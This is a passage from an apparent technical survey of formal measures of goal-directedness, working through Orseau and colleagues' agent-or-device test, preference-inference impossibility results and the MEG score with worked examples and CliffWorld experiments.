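Orseau and colleagues made the system follow six kinds of path. They reported the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers mean better explanations. The last column converts the difference into odds.

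| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Switching between balloons | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

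For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the probability of "agent" is 99.9%. For the wall-following path, the two likelihoods imply the odds in the table, but the paper's final probability implies odds of only 31 million to 1.

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the goal still explains it better than any simple rule for reacting to the next cell. Both explanations do better than guessing among four moves at random, which has a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, per step and 91.5 for the whole route.

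Neither a goal nor a rule explains the random path better than chance. Random guessing would have given a loss of 138.6 over the path's 100 steps, lower than either figure in the table, but the test still returns a 92% probability of "device" because it has no third option. An investigator should therefore compare both explanations with chance before relying on the result.

On the switching path, the system sets out for one balloon and then turns round and heads for another. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this by including agents that change their goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without such agents, the agent score rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the odds become about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device". The evidence is overwhelming either way, but which explanation it favours depends on which goals the investigator included.

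These six paths are demonstrations, chosen because most people would agree on the answers. They show that the test can match those judgements in a small world where the investigator knows the map and the possible goals.

### Rules that contain planners

A more general test would include every rule that a computer could follow. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each rule a Solomonoff prior, under which a program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ. The trouble is that a planner is also a program. Combining it with a goal produces a rule from inputs to outputs, which is a device by definition. If the planner (or "interpreter") is c bits long, every agent also appears among the devices with its weight reduced by a factor of 2^c. It follows that

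M_d(y|x) ≥ 2^−c M_g(y|x),

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record. This limit may be very high, but it depends on how many bits a planner takes in a particular programming language, which has nothing to do with the system under study.

One remedy is a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a rule that contains a planner loses most of its weight. But the test doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so if any device can also be written as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They offer this only as an example, and a different penalty would put the boundary between agents and devices somewhere else.

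### A single choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The first is that in very simple settings, every policy already has a description so short that citing a goal can't shorten it.

The formulas confirm this for a system that repeatedly chooses between left and right in a situation that never changes. Suppose the possible goals are "go left" and "go right". If the system goes left k times out of T, the likelihood is 1/[(T + 1) × C(T,k)] for both devices and agents, so the probability of "agent" stays at 50% whatever the system does and however long the investigator watches.

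The objection is much weaker when the situation varies. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left in ten trials and on the right in another ten, and goes to it every time. The device average treats the two situations separately and gives the record a likelihood of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent average, with "get the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" as the possible goals, gives 1/21. The odds are therefore 5.8 to 1 in favour of "agent", and they rise to 26 to 1 after 50 trials of each kind.

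However, the test can't be used to determine which of the two goals the mouse has. The average over error rates includes rates close to 1, so the record fits a mouse that hates cheese and nearly always makes mistakes as well as it fits one that likes cheese and makes none. Limiting the error rate to less than ½ solves the problem, but only by assuming that the mouse is reasonably competent.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify their pipe-blocking rock as an agent.

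With the averages from the grid experiments, a rock can be classed as an agent. Suppose we treat the rock as having four possible actions, staying put or moving in one of three directions, and consider four goals that each favour a different action. If the rock stays put for 100 steps, the device likelihood is 6/(101 × 102 × 103), or about 1 in 177,000. The agent likelihood is ¼ × 1/101, or 1 in 404. The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore about 440 to 1, and they increase the longer the rock stays put.

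Much of this comes from treating the two sides unequally. The device average is taken over the probabilities of all four actions, while the agent average is taken over only an error rate. If we replace the devices with four rules of the form "always do this, apart from occasional errors", their likelihood is also 1 in 404 and the probability of "agent" returns to 50%.

The objection is still partly right, because no record of a rock in one pipe can show whether the rock fits by accident. A record covering pipes of several widths could show this, since the rock would block only some of them.

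### Every behaviour is optimal for some goal

The rock looked like an agent only because one of the possible goals favoured staying put. An investigator who allows any goal at all will always find one that fits, as with Dennett's lectern. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. The paper pairs a system with an imagined environment that sends it inputs and sometimes produces a "success". The system's supposed goal is for success to happen at least once. The environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

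They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. For a given deterministic policy, they use an environment that produces a success with probability ¾ at each step as long as the system follows the policy. After any deviation, no further success is possible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, but one that deviates at the first step with probability q fails with probability at least q/4, because there is a ¼ chance that it has not already succeeded. The same reasoning applies to later deviations.

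A random policy can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of other policies. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Being optimal for some goal isn't the kind of distinctive behaviour that people might expect a test for agents to detect. McGregor and colleagues name Orseau and colleagues' test as one that would have to overcome this challenge.

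The theorem rules out any test that accepts every goal on equal terms, but it doesn't refute the test that takes account of goals' prior weights when measuring how well they explain the record. Suppose we explain a rock's stillness by saying that it believes any movement will doom it. That goal takes at least as long to describe as the rule "stay put", so under a prior that favours short descriptions, it can't do much better than the rule. MacDermott and colleagues' score, MEG, also avoids the problem, by limiting which utility functions count.

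McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which descriptions of a system's goals and beliefs are natural or useful. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what the system can do. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The driver will take the wrong exit by always turning off and miss both by never turning off. The best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely optimal for a system with limited memory, but never for one with unlimited memory.

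Their framework also shows that an observer can't infer a system's beliefs from its actions without knowing its goal. Suppose a system's first attempt succeeds nine times in ten, but the system can't tell whether it did. After a success, only action A would produce another, and after a failure, only action B would produce a success. A system that wants at least one success should always choose B, because A works only if the first attempt already succeeded. An observer who didn't know the system's goal might wrongly conclude that it expected its first attempt to fail.

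### Goals and irrationality

People often fail to get what they want, so anyone who infers goals from human behaviour has to allow for mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many combinations of p and R produce the same policy.

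Consider a student who is late for every lecture:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Wants to hear the lectures | Underestimates the travel time |
| Wants nothing | Has fixed habits, whatever the reward |
| Wants to do exactly what the student does at each moment | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| Wants to do anything except what the student does at each moment | Always picks the least rewarding action |
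| Wants to miss the lectures | Makes plans that always defeat this aim |

Watching the student in more situations can't show which combination is correct, because each one predicts the student's behaviour in every situation. The choice matters for a machine that is supposed to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

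Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first combination in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any combination that yields the policy π can be used to compute π, so its complexity is at least K(π) − c for some small constant c. The second, third and fourth combinations can be built from π by adding a few lines of code, so their complexity is at most K(π) + c, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. The fifth combination reverses both parts of the first, which takes only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.

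They also conjecture that the explanation most people would give is *more* complex than the others. Their evidence is that people's judgements of irrationality contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted has to separate such effects from their real preferences. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

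This part of the argument is less secure. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour does combine wants with a way of planning, the ordinary explanation is also among the simplest, and choosing the simplest explanation produces a tie instead of a wrong answer. But the observer still can't tell which of the tied explanations is right, and the tie between wanting something and wanting the opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture.

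Penalising computing time doesn't help either. The planner in the third combination runs the student's whole policy once for every possible action, but a slightly longer planner can recognise a reward function of this form and run the policy just once. A speed prior may therefore help to separate agents from devices, but not goals from irrationality.

Information about how a system works inside might help distinguish between goals that explain the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a program, an investigator could check whether it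 estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as the variables in the program mean what their names suggest.

Without such access, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The normative assumption in the agent-or-device test is that errors are random. If a system has four possible moves and always heads straight for the red balloon, it is hard to explain as one that wants to avoid the balloon but keeps making mistakes, because random mistakes would not all point the same way. The assumption did not help with the mouse, because it had only two options and so its mistakes had to point the same way.

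### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine's states

A different approach uses a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat such states as beliefs. An *interpretation map*, ψ, assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden variable h, such as which of two coins someone is tossing. When an input i moves the machine from state m to state m′, the new belief has to be the one that Bayes' rule requires. If the hidden variable doesn't change, this means that

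ψ(h|m′) = P(i|h) ψ(h|m) / Σ P(i|h*) ψ(h*|m),

where the sum is over all possible values h* of the hidden variable.

One example is a machine that stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the flips all come from one of two coins. The first lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. We can interpret a count of d as odds of 2^d to 1 that the first coin is in use, so a count of 3 represents odds of 8 to 1. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, as Bayes' rule requires.

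The same machine also fits other interpretations. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, a count of 3 represents odds of 729 to 1. The machine's workings don't determine which interpretation is right, and there may not be any coins. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for this because a system can reason consistently from false beliefs.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn and the belief never changes. Non-trivial interpretations are harder to find. In a machine with finitely many states, they require that some inputs never lead from certain states to certain others. If every state could follow every other, the same new belief would have to be correct whatever the old one was.

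*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent receives rewards that depend on a hidden state and on its own actions. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as an agent, relative to such a problem, if its beliefs update correctly and its outputs are always optimal given those beliefs, even if it never observes a reward.

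One example comes from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, which represents certainty that the variable is 2. The machine takes action 1, after which the variable is equally likely to be 1 or 2. It then receives a signal that has a probability of 1/5 if the variable is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 that the variable is 1, and the machine's update rule produces the same number.

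Biehl and Virgo ask whether a goal and beliefs are consistent with everything the machine does internally, whereas Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a rule does. Biehl and Virgo therefore need to know how the machine works. They also require the machine to follow Bayesian reasoning exactly, which rules out systems that only approximate it.

Some systems keep something within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19°C and 25°C. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its inputs. The observer chooses what counts as acceptable. The beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

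The theorem sets no minimum on how much the system must "believe". If we define a blocked pipe as the acceptable outcome, a rock of the right size also qualifies, even though it has only one internal state and so its belief about the pipe never changes.

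## Scoring how well a goal predicts a policy

Orseau and colleagues' test has to favour either a goal or a rule, even when neither predicts a system's actions better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead uses chance as its baseline. It measures how much better we predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

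MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does, which is an easier test than comparing the goal with a simple rule. A mouse that steps towards the smell of cheese out of fixed habit gets the same MEG score as a mouse that wants cheese, as long as both behave the same way. A high score therefore means that a goal is useful for predicting the system, but a simple rule might predict it just as well.

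### From a goal to a prediction

To predict what a system will do, we need to know both its goal and how competently it pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every average utility that some policy could achieve, from lowest to highest. If they assumed perfect competence instead, a single mistake would rule the goal out.

Many policies can achieve the same average utility. With the same utilities as before (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it), a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, averages 0.6. So does a mouse that always heads for cheese on the left but heads for cheese on the right only 60% of the time. MEG uses the first policy as its prediction because it is more random. If we know only that a mouse wants cheese, we have no reason to expect it to treat left and right differently, as the second policy does. This choice follows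 the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits what we know, because it adds the fewest assumptions.

This gives a set of predicted policies, one for each level of success. We then find the one that best predicts the observed policy π and subtract the score of a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max E_π[Σ (ln π_m(d|s) − ln(1/n))].

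The maximum is over the predicted policies π_m, and the sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that arise under the observed policy. Natural logarithms give a score in nats.

For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success has the form

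π_m(d|s) = exp(β u(d,s)) / Σ exp(β u(d′,s)),

where u(d,s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the sum is over all available actions d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the better actions become more likely, and in the limit the policy always picks the best one. If β is negative, the worse actions are more likely. Each level of success corresponds to one value of β, so finding the best prediction means finding the best β.

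Under this formula, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, whereas Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at the same rate however serious they are. This difference matters for some of the experimental results below.

### A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five

Consider the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The expected utility is 1 for moving towards the cheese and −1 for moving away, so the predicted probability of moving towards it is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then

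0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the prediction becomes perfect as β approaches infinity, so the average log-probability approaches 0 and the score is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

| Chance of heading for the cheese | Average utility | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
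| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score falls quickly as mistakes become more common. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time gets only 28% of the maximum.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Each trial with the 80% mouse adds 0.19 nats on average, so 20 trials give about 3.9 nats, or odds of 47 to 1. Twenty trials with the perfect mouse give odds of about a million to 1.

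An investigator who has only a record of trials can average over the record instead of the policy. This estimate is unbiased only if the investigator fixes β in advance, though MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. Choosing the β that best fits a short record makes the score too high. For example, a mouse that decides by tossing a coin has a true score of zero, but its estimated score over five trials averages 0.12 nats, because five tosses never split evenly. The error shrinks as the record gets longer.

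### Properties of the score

Doubling the mouse's utilities does not change its preferences, so it should not change a measure of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG stays the same when every utility is multiplied by the same nonzero number or a constant is added to all of them. Policies with equal average utility before the change still have equal average utility after it, so the most random policy at each level stays the same, although the average utility at that level may change. For the mouse, doubling the utilities halves the best β.

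A simpler method would fail this test. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to identify a system's goal rather than how strongly the system pursues it, often uses the same exponential formula with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability would then be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed with the larger utilities. The same change would lower the 80% mouse's score from 0.17 to −0.13, which is worse than guessing.

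The multiplier can also be negative, which turns a liking for cheese into a dislike. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 nats for the goal of *getting* it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's results are accidental, and always missing the cheese by accident is as unlikely as always getting it by accident. Investigators who want to distinguish the two can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random choice.

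MEG is never negative, because the predictions always include a uniform policy and the best prediction can't do worse than that. The upper limit is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, because no action can have a predicted probability above 1. A system that makes 100 decisions with four options each could score up to 138.6 nats, while the mouse with one decision can't exceed 0.69. Raw scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

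A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the single best or single worst policy for the goal. If two of four moves are tied for best, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of ½. A system that always makes one of those two moves then scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats per decision, half of the maximum. A system that perfectly pursues an easy goal therefore scores lower than one that perfectly pursues a demanding goal.

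A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Every policy then gives the same expected utility, and the most random of these policies is to choose uniformly. The trivial agents that Jørgensen and colleagues exclude, whose utility is constant, therefore score zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on awkward cases, including one where the mouse's grid contains no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so any behaviour might seem directed at cheese. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is less of a problem if we treat MEG as a measure of evidence, because a mouse's movements in a grid without cheese can't provide evidence about whether it wants any.

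In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The theorem about goals that a system can't affect may not apply, since the mouse's moves change its route. But if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility and the definition still gives a score of zero. The score can be positive if the utility also depends on the route. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly conclude that the answer depends on how the investigator describes the situation.

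### When the investigator does not know the goal

An investigator may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what it is. For example, a system that recommends online content may be trying to influence users' preferences, but it may not be obvious in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore choose *target variables*, the features of the world that the goal might concern, and consider every utility function that depends only on them. The system's score is the highest that any of these functions achieves.

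If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, a utility function can assign higher utility to getting it, higher utility to missing it, or equal utility to both. The first two kinds always give the same score, and the third gives zero.

The target sometimes has to include things the system doesn't control. Suppose a robot fetches a red cup when asked for red and a blue cup when asked for blue, and the two requests are equally common. If the target is only the cup's colour, the score is zero, because no preference between colours predicts the robot's choices better than chance. If the target also includes the request, a utility function can favour cups that match it, and the score rises to 0.69 nats.

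Adding detail to the target can raise the score but never lower it, because every utility function over the original target is also a function over the more detailed one. If the target includes the system's own actions, some utility function favours exactly what the system does, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The mouse that always goes left scores zero when the target is getting the cheese, but 0.69 nats when the target is the direction it goes.

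For the same reason, scoring a language model on its own text is uninformative. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens (short chunks of text) to choose from and always writes the one it considers most likely. Each token then contributes ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so a 100-token reply scores about 1,080 nats whether it is a careful argument or one word repeated. An investigator could learn more by choosing a target that the text affects, such as whether a program written by the model passes its tests or whether a customer buys something.

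MEG avoids the triviality problem by leaving the system's actions out of the target. This restriction matters even if the target is closely related to the actions. For example, the system that turns right at every step goes round a small square on a grid. If the target is which cells it occupies, a utility function that favours the square's four cells predicts that the system will stay on them, but going round the other way would serve this goal equally well. The prediction therefore divides its probability between two moves at each step, and over a long run the system gets only half of the maximum score. It would get the maximum if the target included the direction of each move. MacDermott and colleagues mention another remedy, penalising complicated utility functions. Orseau and colleagues' weights on goals can work in this way.

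A system's score may also be misleadingly low if the system is trying to bring about something that the investigator didn't think to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A low score means that those variables provide little evidence, and the system may still have a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related problem of telling how specific a goal is. They ask how to distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win by a certain margin, or a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants a particular kind. When the behaviour fits both goals, MEG tends to give the narrower one a higher score, because fewer policies achieve it. A player who always wins by a wide margin will usually score higher on "win by a wide margin" than on "win", even if the player cares only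 about winning and is much better than the opponents.

### Means that look like ends

Systems often pursue one thing for the sake of another. A mouse might want cheese only because the cheese will keep it from being hungry later. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem about when such a means looks like a goal in its own right. Let T be the final target and S the intermediate one. If the system's decisions carry no further information about T once we know S, then

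MEG_T ≤ MEG_S.

The system then appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate target as towards the final one. MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate target a *pseudo-terminal goal*.

To prove this, we start with any utility function over the final target and give each intermediate outcome the average utility that follows from it. For example, suppose the mouse will be full in an hour with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't, and being full is worth +1 and being hungry −1. Getting the cheese is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and missing it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Every policy has the same expected utility under the new function as under the old one, so both functions produce the same predictions. The highest score over all utility functions of the intermediate target is therefore at least as high as the highest score over those of the final target.

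The intermediate target can also have a strictly higher score. Suppose a mouse can choose cheese, bread or a pebble, and always chooses cheese. If cheese and bread are equally filling, its score for being full is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats, because that goal gives no reason to prefer cheese to bread. Its score for the kind of food is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

The theorem's condition excludes cases in which the best means depends on the circumstances. If half of all days are wet, someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days scores 0.69 nats for being suitably equipped, but zero for having an umbrella, because they have one only half the time. Knowing whether they have an umbrella isn't enough to tell whether they are suitably equipped, because that also depends on the weather, which influenced their decision.

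MacDermott and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an investigator needn't look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. A system that is goal-directed towards something next week must also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, provided that its decisions affect next week only through tomorrow. But an investigator can't tell from a high score whether the system values something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. Kenton and colleagues' method can distinguish the two cases if an experimenter cuts the link between cheese and hunger.

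### Calculating the score

The calculation takes a few lines for a single decision, but when the system makes many decisions, the value of each action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues give two algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the system always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the system's action.

The first algorithm is for a known utility function. It starts with some value of β and works backwards from the last decision. The value of a move is

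Q(s,d) = E[U + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s′,d′))],

where U is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state and the sum is over the moves d′ available there. The predicted policy then chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). When β is very large, the second term is simply the value of the best next move, as in ordinary planning. At lower values it allows for the predicted policy's randomness at later steps.

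The algorithm then compares the average utility of the observed policy with that of the predicted policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if it does worse. With the 80% mouse, β might start at 0, where the predicted policy averages 0. The mouse averages 0.6, so if the algorithm adds the whole difference to β, the next value is 0.6. The predicted policy now averages 0.54, and the following values of β are 0.66 and 0.68, approaching ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues showed that prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure can't settle on the wrong value. If the observed policy is optimal, the best β is infinite, and the score approaches the right answer without reaching it.

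The second algorithm is for cases where the utility function is unknown. It represents the function with a neural network that maps the target variables to a utility. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β, raising the utility of outcomes that the observed policy produces more often than the predicted policy does.

The result is a lower bound on the true score. The quality of the prediction can have many local maxima as the weights vary, and the algorithm may stop at one that isn't the highest. Any utility function it finds is one of those under consideration, so its score can't exceed the true one. A low result may therefore mean that the system has no goal involving the target variables, or that the search failed to find a utility function that predicts its behaviour well. If the investigator estimates the averages from samples, even the lower bound is approximate. Both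 algorithms require a way to run different policies in the environment, such as a simulator.

### Experiments on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. The squares between them along the top row are a cliff. The agent receives +10 whenever it is on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up than it intended, towards the cliff.

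In one experiment, the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four, and calculated an optimal policy for each size. They scored each policy for the actual reward and for an unknown utility function over the agent's position. The second score varies with the network's random starting weights, so the table gives the average of several runs with a margin of error.

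| Squares in the goal region | Score for the known goal (nats) | Score for an unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score in the middle column falls because more policies do well as the region grows, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that region. The fall doesn't mean that the agent was trying less hard, since all four policies are optimal. A score of 37.8 nats corresponds to odds of about 26 quadrillion to 1 over random movement, and 16.8 nats to about 20 million to 1. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation, and MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss it. Each region has its own optimal policy, so the scores need not fall steadily.

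The scores for an unknown goal hardly change. Under the optimal policies, the agent heads for the nearest part of the region, so the algorithm finds a utility function that rewards only those squares and predicts the agent's moves better than the actual reward, for which the researchers calculated the policy. With four goal squares, the narrower goal scores 35.4 nats and the actual one 18.9. An investigator who didn't know the actual reward might conclude that the agent cared only about the nearest squares.

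The first row shows the effect of the lower bound. The actual reward depends only on the agent's position, so the best utility function over positions must score at least 37.8 nats, but the search found functions that averaged only 34.3 nats.

In the other experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy except that it made a random move some fraction of the time.

| Random moves | Score for the known goal (nats) | Score for an unknown goal (nats) |
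|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores approach zero as the agent's behaviour becomes random, as they should. But the known-goal score falls surprisingly early. If the goal region is a single square, it drops from 37.8 nats to 2.4 when only 10% of moves are random, although the agent still heads for the goal nine times in ten. An ideal predictor that knew the agent's best moves and its error rate would lose only about a quarter to a third of the evidence. The unknown-goal score drops by about that much, from 34.3 nats to 26.1.

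The likely reason is that MEG's predicted policy almost never makes a serious mistake when β is high, while the agent in this experiment is as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as in a safe place. A few random moves near the cliff are therefore enough to lower β, and a low β predicts the agent's non-random moves badly.

As a smaller example, suppose an agent makes two choices, each between two options, with ten times as much at stake in the second. It gets each choice right 95% of the time. An agent that never made mistakes would score 1.39 nats, and a predictor that knew the 95% success rate would achieve 0.99. But MEG has to use one value of β for both choices, so it can reach at most 0.64 nats. With a utility function that put equal amounts at stake in both choices, it would reach 0.99. In CliffWorld, the search for an unknown goal can make the same kind of adjustment by finding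 utilities under which the agent's mistakes lose less utility.

A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the system pursues the goal but makes serious mistakes as readily as harmless ones. Whether this is a fault in the measure depends on what the investigator wants to know. Somebody who walks off cliffs as readily as they take a wrong turn on a lawn doesn't act much like a person who cares about cliffs. But a robot with a faulty motor might do the same, even if its designers had programmed it to avoid them.

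The unknown-goal scores also call for some caution, because MEG has no penalty for searching through many utility functions. An investigator who tries enough functions will find one that fits well, and the score of 26.1 nats isn't adjusted for this search. Orseau and colleagues' test accounts for the search by averaging over the possible goals instead of taking the best one.

MacDermott and colleagues ran these small experiments on a laptop, with policies they had constructed themselves. The experiments show that the algorithms work in a grid of 40 squares, but not whether they would work for a large network in a complicated environment, where the calculations may take too long.

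### Ability, other agents and later measures

The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time might have a perfect sense of smell and not care much about cheese, or it might want cheese badly but smell it in the wrong place one time in five. MEG gives the same score of 0.19 nats in both cases if the record contains only the cheese's actual position and the mouse's moves.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that separates ability from effort by comparing a system's performance with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random and a negative score means worse than random. The mouse with the faulty nose would score 1 because it does as well as its nose allows, while the mouse with the perfect nose would score less. A score above 1 would mean that the investigator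 had underestimated the system's capabilities. Unlike MEG, this measure distinguishes a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, but the investigator has to measure the relevant capabilities first.

MEG can make the same distinction if the investigator knows what the mouse smelled on each trial. For a mouse whose nose is right 80% of the time, the best policy is to follow the smell. A mouse that always does so reaches the maximum of 0.69 nats, even though it misses the cheese one time in five. This works for limits on what a system can observe, but a system that observes everything and can't work out the best move will still get a low score.

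MEG is also harder to apply when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch the other's moves. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the causal graph contains a loop, which the graphs behind MEG don't allow. Game theory has methods for handling such loops, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An investigator could avoid the loop by treating the second mouse's present behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. The score would then show how well a goal predicts the first mouse's behaviour against that particular opponent, and it might change as soon as the opponent learned something new.

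Rajcic and Søgaard think such problems support their view that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses goal-directedness as a premise in an argument about human control of AI, accepts that a score depends on which goals are considered but sees this as a strength. A measure like MEG requires investigators to state their interpretation, so others can check it or propose a different goal and compare the scores.

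## What tests on trained networks and language models have found

The mouse and grid examples in earlier sections mostly follow rules that somebody wrote down. A trained network is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which goal, if any, its training has produced. Its behaviour during training often fits several goals equally well.

### The coin at the end of the level

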